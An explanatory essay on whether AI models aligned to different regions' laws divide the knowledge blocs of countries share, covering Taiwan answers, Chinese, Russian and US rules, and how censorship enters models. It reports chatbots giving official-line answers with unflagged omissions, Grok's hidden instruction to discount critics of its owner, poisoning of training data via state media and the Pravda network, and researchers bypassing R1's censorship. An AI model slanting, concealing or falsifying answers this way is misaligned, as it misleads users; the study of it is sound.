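# Will AI models aligned to different regions divide what blocs of countries hold in common as knowledge?

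## What is shared epistemic ground, and how could AI models divide it?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The public uses them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name. Developers can shape a model's answers to fit the laws, official positions or values of one country or region, which is called region-specific alignment. The law requires some of this alignment, as in China, where providers must keep certain content out of their products.

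Different blocs of countries could rely on differently aligned models. A bloc is a group of countries that share rules on information or depend on the same AI suppliers, though its boundaries are imprecise. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), a paper on how models' political answers shift with the language of the question, raises the possibility that such models will act as "algorithmic echo chambers" and aggravate conflicts between states. Whether they would depends on what people in different blocs already have in common.

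The status of Taiwan, for example, is a contested question, meaning one on which governments or national publics hold conflicting positions. The People's Republic of China claims the island. The government in Taipei, officially the Republic of China, has run it since 1949 and rejects the claim. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether Taiwan is a country. Both answers below are invented illustrations.

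> Illustration A: No. Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and the United Nations settled the matter in 1971 with Resolution 2758.

> **Illustration B.** Governments disagree about Taiwan's status. Taiwan has its own elected leaders, army and currency, but Beijing claims it and few states formally recognise it. UN Resolution 2758 gave China's seat to Beijing, and Beijing and Taipei dispute whether it decided anything about Taiwan.

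Chatbots have given answers close to both of these. In tests for Hong Kong Free Press' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), DeepSeek's reply described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times". ChatGPT's reply called the question complex and distinguished the island's independence in practice from its disputed legal status.

Illustration A is an official-line answer, which presents a government's position as settled fact. It also contains an omission, because it leaves out Taiwan's separate government without any sign that something is missing. In a refusal, the model declines, returns an error or gives a stock phrase. For example, when the same reporters asked DeepSeek about the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, it suggested talking about something else.

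### Three things people can share or lose

Shared epistemic ground consists of the facts, standards of evidence and trusted sources that people on both sides accept and know the other side accepts. The two sides can share some of these without sharing the others.

Facts are the easiest part of shared epistemic ground to check. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek's answer cited Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot, an American product, cited a fake news site for a similar figure. In an experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT's answer to a closely related question traced the reported numbers to Chinese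 state media and affiliated accounts. Two people who accepted these different answers would disagree about a number that has nothing to do with anyone's values, and each would cite a source the other has no reason to believe.

People who know the same facts can still have different standards of evidence and disagree about which facts matter. Beijing's 2022 white paper on Taiwan, which the Chinese Consulate General in Penang republished, begins its case with a gazetteer from the year 230 and relies heavily on the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which the Allies said Japan should return Taiwan to China. It dismisses the Treaty of San Francisco, the later peace treaty with Japan, as illegal and invalid. The Taipei Economic and Cultural Office in New York, which speaks for Taiwan's government there, starts from the present, arguing that only a government elected by Taiwan's 23.5 million people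 can represent them.

The remaining part is knowledge of what the other side believes. The standard account comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose *Common Ground* (2002) explains what speakers take for granted in conversation. He defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason. Acceptance is broader than belief, since a negotiator can temporarily accept a claim without believing it.

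Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had emailed them together, her visit would have been common ground. Chatbot answers are like the separate emails. Even if a billion people received the same answer about Taiwan, each would have received it privately, and nobody could be sure what the others had read.

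Stalnaker calls a conversation's context defective when the parties take different things for granted, and he notes that this can go unnoticed. Sometimes the mismatch is easy to fix, as when Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" and Bob corrects her. It is harder to fix when Bob can tell that Alice is assuming something but cannot work out what. A reader of Illustration B would know roughly what a reader of Illustration A believes, because B reports Beijing's claim, but a reader of A would not learn from it that anyone disagrees.

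The theory must be relaxed somewhat to apply to whole countries. Stalnaker wrote about people who can correct each other on the spot, and philosophers dispute whether even they hold the endless levels of belief that the definition requires. For blocs, the first two levels are enough, namely what people on both sides accept and whether they know that the others accept it.

### Disagreement is not fragmentation

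Two sides can quarrel bitterly over Taiwan and still share most of this ground, as they do with United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758. The UN's *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971) gives the text and the vote, 76 to 35 with 17 abstentions. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes the sentence that expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the leader whose government had retreated to Taiwan. Taiwan's foreign ministry quotes the same sentence in a reply reported by the news service Focus Taiwan.

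Taipei and Beijing read the 1971 UN resolution in opposite ways. Taipei argues that it never mentions Taiwan and so decided only who represents China. Beijing answers that the UN accepts representatives only from sovereign states, and that Taiwan is part of China rather than a sovereign state, so there was no separate Taiwanese delegation to name. This assumes what Taipei denies. But Beijing also cites evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption: later opinions from the UN's own legal office, which treated Taiwan as a province of China without separate status. The dispute is therefore about whether "China" in the resolution included Taiwan, and whether later UN practice can settle what the text doesn't specify. An outsider could follow that argument and have a fair idea of what evidence would support each side.

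Fragmentation begins when people can no longer have this argument. They may never learn that the resolution's wording is disputed, or they may learn this along with a reason to ignore anyone who disputes it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates these two conditions in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices. This can happen innocently, because people get their news from friends who resemble them, or through outside interference such as state censorship and algorithmic filtering. In an echo chamber, members may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. They place inflated trust in insiders, presume that outsiders are dishonest or unreliable, and must agree with a core set of beliefs to belong.

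Bubbles and echo chambers call for different remedies. Exposure to the missing information can burst a bubble. In an echo chamber it may backfire, because leaders can warn members in advance that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs. When outsiders do, this confirms the warning and members trust the leaders more. Nguyen points out that data on what people read can therefore be evidence against the existence of bubbles without being evidence against the existence of echo chambers.

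Illustration A would put its reader in a bubble, because it omits the other side without discrediting it. Beijing's white paper does discredit the other side, calling the opposing reading of Resolution 2758 a "political ploy" to contain China. A chatbot that repeated this as fact would also teach users to distrust that side. A refusal also leaves information out, but the user can see that it does. Bubbles are supposed to be the easier problem, but that depends on users being able to reach other sources. Where a state filters the chatbot and also blocks foreign websites, users have few other places to look.

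### How a model differs from a recommender system

A political line can get into a chatbot at several points. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up the framings common there. In post-training, developers use examples and ratings to make the answers they prefer more likely. They then add written instructions that accompany each conversation, and sometimes filters, which are separate programs that screen a question or a finished answer and substitute a stock phrase. Some models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. A user who does so avoids the company's filters but keeps the effects of its training.

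Many chatbots also search the web before answering, which can tilt their answers in ways no developer intended. The Japan Institute of International Affairs tested nine models on 15 disputes between Japan and China. Answers to its English questions cited Chinese state and party media 690 times and 19 major Japanese news organisations 99 times (陳, 2026, *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中*). Most large Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers.

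A recommender system, the software behind a social media feed, selects and ranks existing posts, videos or articles for each user separately. The items have authors, and a user can see that one post contradicts another. A model composes a new answer in a single voice and may leave out disagreements among its sources, though it doesn't have to. ChatGPT's answer about the petition included the source of the numbers, which a feed rarely provides. A feed is also tailored to individual tastes, so two neighbours can see quite different things, while a regional model gives them much the same answer and gives people abroad a different one.

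That is why it matters whether a division runs within blocs or between them. Within-bloc division is disagreement among people in the same bloc, and between-bloc division is the gap between the average beliefs of two blocs. Suppose four people rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agree that Taiwan is part of China. The ratings are 3 and 9 in bloc X, and 1 and 7 in bloc Y. The averages, 6 and 4, are close, and most of the disagreement is within the blocs. If the ratings change to 7 and 9 in X, and 1 and 3 in Y, the overall variance is still 10, but the part between the blocs rises from 1 to 9. People now agree more with others in their own bloc, while the blocs' averages have moved to 8 and 2. A study of only one country would record this as a fall in polarisation.

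### The argument in four premises

The case that regional models will fragment shared ground needs four claims to hold together:

1. Models give different answers to contested questions.
2. People in different blocs use different models.
3. The answers change what people believe.
4. The change exceeds what people's earlier sources would have produced.

Researchers test whether models differ by asking many of them the same questions. An origin effect is a difference between models from different countries when the language is the same, and a language effect is a change in one model's answers when the language changes. The Japanese institute found many language effects. Across the nine models it tested, 33.8% of answers in Chinese matched Beijing's position, compared with 16.8% in Japanese. When asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang ten times in each language, the Chinese model Kimi denied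 them nine times in Chinese and refused to answer every time in Japanese and English.

The results of these tests depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. The Japanese figure measures agreement with Beijing rather than error. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested 17 models on Taiwan and passed only answers that acknowledged its sovereignty and self-government. The paper reports language bias in 15 of the models, but its own results show identical marks in Chinese and English for four of them, so the count cannot exceed 13. Scoring can also group refusals with false answers. In a NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Refusals account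 for most of that gap, and although they fail to inform users, they don't teach them a falsehood.

Usage data by country and type of question is needed to establish whether blocs use different models. Lin and Blachez note that Western businesses are adopting Chinese models because they cost less. If that continues, people in one bloc will encounter several countries' positions, and some of the division will occur within the bloc. Division may not require different models, because people could also get different answers from the same model in different languages. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of three American models on twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning responses shifted with the language. However, *The Shibboleth Effect* reports a pooled language effect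 for Western models that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The best evidence on changes in belief comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different models and measure their views before and after, then again some weeks later to see which changes lasted. It also matters how many people ask models about politics and whether they trust the answers.

The comparison with earlier sources is the claim most easily forgotten, and a little algebra shows how much hangs on it. Let G be the gap between two blocs' average beliefs that newspapers, schools, search engines and feeds would have left. Let D be the distance between the answers of the two blocs' models on the same scale. Suppose a share u of people in each bloc ask, that they are typical of their bloc, and that each moves a fraction k of the way towards the answer. The gap then changes by

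u × k × (D − G).

Suppose two blocs' average beliefs are 2 points apart and their AI models give answers 8 points apart. If a quarter of the people in each bloc ask their model and move a tenth of the way toward its answer, the gap between the blocs grows by 0.15 points. If the answers are only 1 point apart, the gap shrinks slightly. Models that give different answers can therefore narrow a division, as long as their answers differ less than people's beliefs did beforehand.

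The wording of DeepSeek's line about sacred territory, for example, echoes the white paper and China's constitution, so a reader in Beijing had probably met it many times before any chatbot existed, though it might be new to a reader in Nairobi. An experiment testing this claim needs a comparison group that looks the question up in its usual sources. Comparing the model's users with people who looked up nothing would attribute to the model effects that a newspaper would have had anyway.

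## What do governments require AI models to say or leave out?

Seven Chinese central government bodies jointly issued the country's main regulation on chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It lists broad duties and prohibitions but never mentions Taiwan, Tiananmen or Xinjiang, so companies must work out for themselves which answers would break it. Rules elsewhere are often just as general. They differ mainly in whom they bind and in whether they forbid certain answers, call for a particular outlook or set conditions for selling to the state.

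### China: a test before release

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity, harms the nation's image, or is "fake and harmful". A chatbot that called Taiwan an independent country would clearly risk violating the ban on inciting separatism. The clause on the nation's image is much broader, because a true statement can harm that image. Article 4 also requires providers to make their content more accurate and reliable, but the Measures contain no rule for cases where an accurate statement would harm the nation's image.

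The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to that public, and they don't apply to chatbots that Chinese companies offer only abroad. But if a company trains one model for both markets, the rules may still affect its foreign users. Article 20 also lets the internet regulator ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. This is relevant to the second premise of the fragmentation argument because it steers people in China towards Chinese models.

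Under Article 17, any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system. A company with its own model must complete a national filing. A company whose app calls a model that has already completed that filing registers with a local office and must show users the model's name and number.

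By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to a notice from the regulator, 国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These totals overstate the variety of answers available, because the registered apps all use models that someone else has filed.

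Technical standards set the content of the assessment. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a Huawei subsidiary, so some of the companies being assessed helped to write the standard.

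Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern the core socialist values and repeat the prohibitions in Article 4, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical advice. The company writes its own questions and tests its model on samples of them. The thresholds are the same in both versions:

| Type of question | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
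|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, the model may give up to 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The company must also keep a screening list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks to core socialist values. It must update the keywords every week and the questions every month to keep up with the news.

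The 90% pass rate leaves room for many unacceptable answers about core socialist values. A company needs only 50 questions on each of the eight risks to those values, which makes 400 in a bank of 2,000. A model that gave unacceptable answers to half of those and made no other mistakes would score about 90% and pass. The refusal test is stricter, and a cautious company would put the questions that most worry the authorities in that test.

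The limit on wrongful refusals probably does more to shape political answers. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by refusing everything about China. Its model has to discuss these subjects without harming the nation's image, and the safest way to do that is to give the official account. This is an inference about incentives, since neither version of the standard supplies approved answers. Official-line answers matter for fragmentation because users may not recognise them as such, whereas they can see a refusal.

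The standards also require companies to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Companies must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standards set no ratio. In its 2024 document, TC260 also barred companies from training on information that Chinese law blocks, required anyone building on another company's model to choose one that had completed the filing, and told providers to guide their models towards "positive" content. The main text of the 2025 standard omits these three rules, although the CAC's registration route still assumes that the underlying model has completed the filing.

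It is less clear how strictly the authorities hold companies to these numbers. The 90% pass rate is in the main text of the 2025 standard, but the refusal rates, question bank sizes and keyword list are in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast. But one of the standard's stated purposes is to support the filing process, and companies that can't launch without filing have little reason to ignore it.

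### Russia: rewards for passing a values check

Russia has a law on AI models but does not yet have a test for them. Vladimir Putin signed the country's first federal law on AI on 26 July 2026, after the State Duma passed it on 8 July and the upper house approved it on 17 July (Кузнецов, 2026, *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*). The law creates two privileged categories of model. "Sovereign" models may use only Russian components, while "national" models may include open components from abroad. *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (Гончарук, 2026), an article in the government's newspaper, reports that both must comply with Russian law and with traditional spiritual and moral values.

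A presidential decree of November 2022 lists those values, which include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family and historical memory. But on contested questions, the requirement to comply with Russian law may matter more. Russia's constitution lists Crimea as part of the country, and its criminal code punishes public calls to violate Russia's territorial integrity. If a model answered that Crimea belongs to Ukraine, an examiner would have legal grounds to fail it without citing the values.

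*Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026), published on the community site LINUX.ORG.RU, quotes at length a Russian bill on AI development that Putin later signed. The bill covered models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It left the government to decide how to check these models against the law and traditional values. Most of the bill was due to take effect on 1 September 2026 and the rest on 1 March 2027.

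The Ministry of Digital Development has published only a draft of the procedure for that check. The independent television channel Дождь (TV Rain) found the draft on the government's portal for draft regulations on 30 November 2026 and reported it in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). Until the government adopts a procedure, nobody can know which questions examiners will ask or what share of the answers must be acceptable.

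The check will be voluntary, and a favourable report from a testing laboratory will make a model eligible for state support and government contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). Кодачигов's *Отборная модель* (2026), published while the law was still a bill, reported that Russia would not ban foreign models and that the rules would apply to the state sector. The law does not prohibit Russians from using foreign chatbots.

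Russian developers are under more pressure than "voluntary" suggests, though. The bill exempted those training sovereign or national models from copyright claims and gave them access to data from federal information systems. A competitor without either status would have to negotiate with rights holders or train on freely licensed material. Some users will also have to choose a model with one of the two statuses. The government has yet to name these users, but *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* predicts that they will include state bodies and critical infrastructure. Those already running another model may keep it until 1 September 2032.

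A "national" model might not follow a purely Russian line, because a Russian company is allowed to build one from a foreign open-weight model, provided that it controls and adjusts the parameters itself and the result passes the check. If the company started from a Chinese model, whatever that model had learned about Taiwan might remain unless someone in Russia had a reason to remove it.

Russia and Belarus also plan to build a joint "patriotic AI" model, whereas the July law sets conditions for models that companies build themselves.

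### The United States: conditions on federal purchases

American rules on political answers apply to models the federal government buys. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

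The order's principles alone would favour something like Illustration B, the answer that set out both sides of the dispute over Taiwan. But all the dogmas the order names come from one side of American politics, and its opening section objects to finding concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism in models. Researchers study both concepts and disagree about how much they explain, so a supplier could reasonably wonder whether a careful summary of that research would count as truth-seeking or as dogma.

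In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 on how agencies must apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain documents from suppliers, such as the rules for acceptable use and a description of the model. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum contains no question bank or pass rate like China's, so much depends on the officials who manage each contract. A later president could revoke the order without Congress because it is not a statute.

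The order may affect private users indirectly. A company that sells the same model to the government and the public may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to maintain two versions. It could instead add written instructions to the government's version alone. The order requires neither, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

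### Europe and India: bans, and a telephone call's worth of pressure

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require a model to take any position on a political or historical question. It bans some manipulative techniques and requires labels on certain AI-generated content. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Examples in the Act's preamble include harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The preamble does not create duties by itself, and the Act contains no list of correct answers. Someone worried about official truth could still object that a regulator would have to decide what "false" covers.

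National criminal law is stricter on a few subjects. Germany punishes public denial of the Holocaust where it is liable to disturb the peace, and France has had a similar offence since 1990. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise denial of genocide when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. In November 2025, French prosecutors examined posts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. These laws predate chatbots, and it is unsettled who is responsible under them for what a chatbot writes.

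Countries can have different laws on content without their users getting different answers from AI models. Holocaust denial is illegal in Germany and legal in the United States, but a developer that trains its model to describe the Holocaust accurately satisfies German law and can give Americans the same answer. A ban leads to different answers in two countries only if the model would otherwise have given the banned answer, or if the company responds by removing accurate material too.

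A government can press for changes without a detailed statute, as India's did in 2024. That February, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and a minister publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable models. Two weeks later, after the industry objected, it dropped the permission requirement but still wanted warnings that such models could be wrong. Although no rule mentioned the prime minister, a company that had followed the episode would have learned that answers like Gemini's could cause it trouble.

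### When companies adapt by choice

Companies can also adapt a chatbot to a country without an order from its government. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, permits such localisation. Unless the law requires it, localisation should not override any principle above the level of a "guideline", a default that users and developers can change. A version for one country can therefore use local examples, manners and school curricula while keeping the more basic rules.

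The exception for legal compliance is important for contested questions because a company can promise never to alter facts to please local taste and still omit them when a law demands it. How much a global chatbot varies from country to country then depends on each country's laws and on whether the company chooses to comply, leave the market or contest the demand.

### Four kinds of pressure

A ban on content rules out some answers and lets the company choose among the rest. For example, a model banned from promoting separatism could respond to the question of whether Taiwan is a country by refusing, reciting the official line or describing the dispute in careful terms. A rule that demands a viewpoint leaves fewer options, because a neutral answer may fail to uphold the required values. China's Measures combine both kinds of rule, and the limit on refusals makes it harder for a model to avoid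 answering.

A purchasing condition, such as the American order, uses money to influence companies, and it affects the public only if the company sells everyone the same model. Russia's law uses contracts and subsidies to reward a viewpoint, so it could influence Russian models widely without obliging anyone to use them. Voluntary adaptation is the easiest to reverse but the hardest to observe from outside, because a company that changes an answer in one country has no law to cite and may have no duty to tell anyone.

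## How does a political line get into a model, and can it be removed?

A downloaded copy of a model keeps the effects of its training but not the company's filters, so whether one country's rules reach users in another depends partly on whether the company applied them in training or only through filters. Many products outside China start from such a copy. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 39% of the modified models that developers created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues from the research group China Media Project.

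A political line can reach an answer by six main routes:

| Route | Who controls it | What a user sees | Does it persist in a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The developer, and whoever publishes heavily on the web | An ordinary answer with one side's framing | Yes |
| Post-training | The developer | A refusal, a stock answer or a milder slant | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |
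| Hidden instructions | The company running the chatbot | Usually nothing | No, the new operator writes its own |
| Filters | The company running the chatbot | A warning, a stock phrase or an answer that vanishes | No |
| Web search | The company, its search provider and the sites it finds | Often a list of sources | No, the new operator chooses the search tool |
| Another model's outputs | The developer, perhaps unknowingly | Nothing that reveals the origin | Yes |

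### What the model learns

Developers choose the text for pretraining but write almost none of it, so a state that publishes heavily in one language can influence models without contacting the companies that build them. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that such media make up 1.64% of the documents in one large Chinese-language web collection. Fortune (2026) reports that after the paper's researchers retrained a model on 64,000 state-scripted examples, it stopped calling China an autocracy and described it as democratic.

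Users are unlikely to notice this kind of influence because the answers read like any others. *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (China Media Project, 2025) reports that when asked about natural disasters in China, DeepSeek's R1 model treated government figures as infallible and described the official response as effective and humane. DeepSeek has published R1's parameters but not the text it was trained on, so outsiders can't easily tell whether such answers come from pretraining or post-training.

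Refusals and stock answers are easier to trace. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on many sensitive subjects it skips this step. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in the model itself, without the filters on DeepSeek's website. The researchers drew up 96 sensitive subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and an OpenAI model, dropped any that American models treated as unsafe, and kept those that R1 refused or gave a stock answer to.

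This left 10,030 questions in English. R1 openly refused 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock praise of China or its government's position. For example, a user who asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement read that Taiwan had been Chinese since ancient times.

The researchers kept only the questions that R1 failed, so this set can't show how often R1 fails. To measure that, they generated 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. On 66 of the subjects, R1 gave a stock answer or a refusal to all 30. It answered most freely on the Great Leap Forward, but even there it gave a stock answer or a refusal two-thirds of the time.

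DeepSeek seems to have added most of this behaviour late in training. V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave stock answers or refusals to only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. This comparison makes V3 look somewhat better than it is, since the researchers had chosen questions that R1 failed on, but R1's results on the new questions suggest that most of the gap is real. Naseh and colleagues also got R1 to answer nearly 98% of the questions in full without changing its parameters, which means that post-training had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it.

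Early reports that R1 answered freely on ordinary computers probably don't contradict these results, because R1 has 671 billion parameters and is far too big for a home machine. Those users were most likely running one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek released after training them on R1's outputs. These models gave refusals or stock answers to at most 0.3% of the same questions.

The downloaded version of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, while the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter. DeepSeek and Alibaba work under the same Chinese law, but DeepSeek built its restrictions into R1's parameters and Alibaba relied mainly on controls outside the model.

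### Instructions and filters around the model

Companies give their chatbots written instructions that users normally don't see and that outsiders often discover by accident. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Such an instruction takes minutes to write and applies to every user at once, but it isn't stored in the model's parameters, so someone who copies the parameters doesn't get it.

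Filters leave more evidence. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined five Chinese chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study for the 2026 NDSS security conference. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger blocking and prepared each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025, they put all 240 versions to each chatbot five times. They also recorded the data travelling between the companies' servers and their own browser, which revealed text that a company had sent and then hidden from the user.

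Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao only 14. The study measured only blocking by filters separate from the model, which wouldn't block an answer that repeats the official line, so Doubao's low count doesn't show that its answers are candid.

All five chatbots had filters on the user's question and on the answer as the model produced it, and three could also block after a web search. The question filters were very consistent. Those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao stopped the same questions in all five rounds, including a question in Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The answer filters were inconsistent because a model words its reply differently each time. They stopped an answer at least once in 349 cases, but in every round in only 29 of those, although the study's figures for each service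 add up to 32.

When researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the website then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. Users of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes briefly see an answer like this before it disappears. On DeepSeek, however, a blocked question looks the same as a refusal from the model, so users can't tell which part of the system is responsible.

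The filters also affected people outside China. In smaller tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, Ablove and colleagues found the same blocking on these companies' websites.

### What a chatbot finds when it searches

Web search can make a chatbot's answers depart from its developer's political line. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One ran on Hugging Face without internet access and the other on Kimi's international website with search. The offline version gave pro-government answers on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The online version used sources such as Human Rights Watch and gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. On Xinjiang, it began to draw on foreign material but then refused to continue.

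The downloadable version of Kimi followed the official line more closely than the version on Moonshot's website, the reverse of what Naseh and colleagues found for QwQ. Colville and colleagues think search explains the difference, but they couldn't isolate its effect because Moonshot had also given the online version extra training.

Searching the web can also trigger a chatbot's own filters. In the study by Ablove and colleagues, 22% of DeepSeek's attempts to answer were not blocked when it searched, compared with 88% when it didn't. Foreign pages may have introduced forbidden material, though DeepSeek may also have searched more often for riskier questions. Search results from the five services included Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which people in mainland China can't normally open. Baidu's chatbot, by contrast, took 45% of its links from Baidu's own domain.

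Outsiders can also try to influence chatbots' answers through search. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the "Pravda network", a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It argued that the network was flooding the web with falsehoods so that models would learn from or retrieve them.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found the problem much rarer. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in English from Manchester and Bern, with four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, although about ten others presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

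The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations appeared in answers to very specific questions modelled on the network's stories. Questions about famous falsehoods, which reputable media had already debunked, produced none. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

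The lower figure is better documented, but the audit doesn't refute the grooming theory. It assumes that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of question. A campaign would more plausibly succeed in a data void, where nobody else had written anything, and that is where the audit found the citations. The grooming and data-void explanations can therefore both be true. The audit's strongest finding is that people asking ordinary questions are unlikely to meet these falsehoods. It can't show whether any of the falsehoods had entered the models' training, because all four chatbots could search the web.

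A company can remove a bad site from its search results in an afternoon, but a falsehood learned in pretraining stays in the model's parameters. Reliable publishers can also create voids unintentionally, as large Japanese newspapers may have done by blocking AI crawlers.

### Training on another model's answers

Developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation, because it costs less than paying people to write examples. The new model can learn political answers along with the useful ones. Naseh and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on a standard set of 1,000 examples plus some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 added answers, the model gave stock answers or refusals to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with ten it did so for 82%.

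The restrictions spread to other Chinese political subjects. The model's scores in mathematics and science barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores wouldn't have noticed the restrictions. However, the experiment started from a Chinese model, and a model not derived from a Chinese one might need more examples to learn them.

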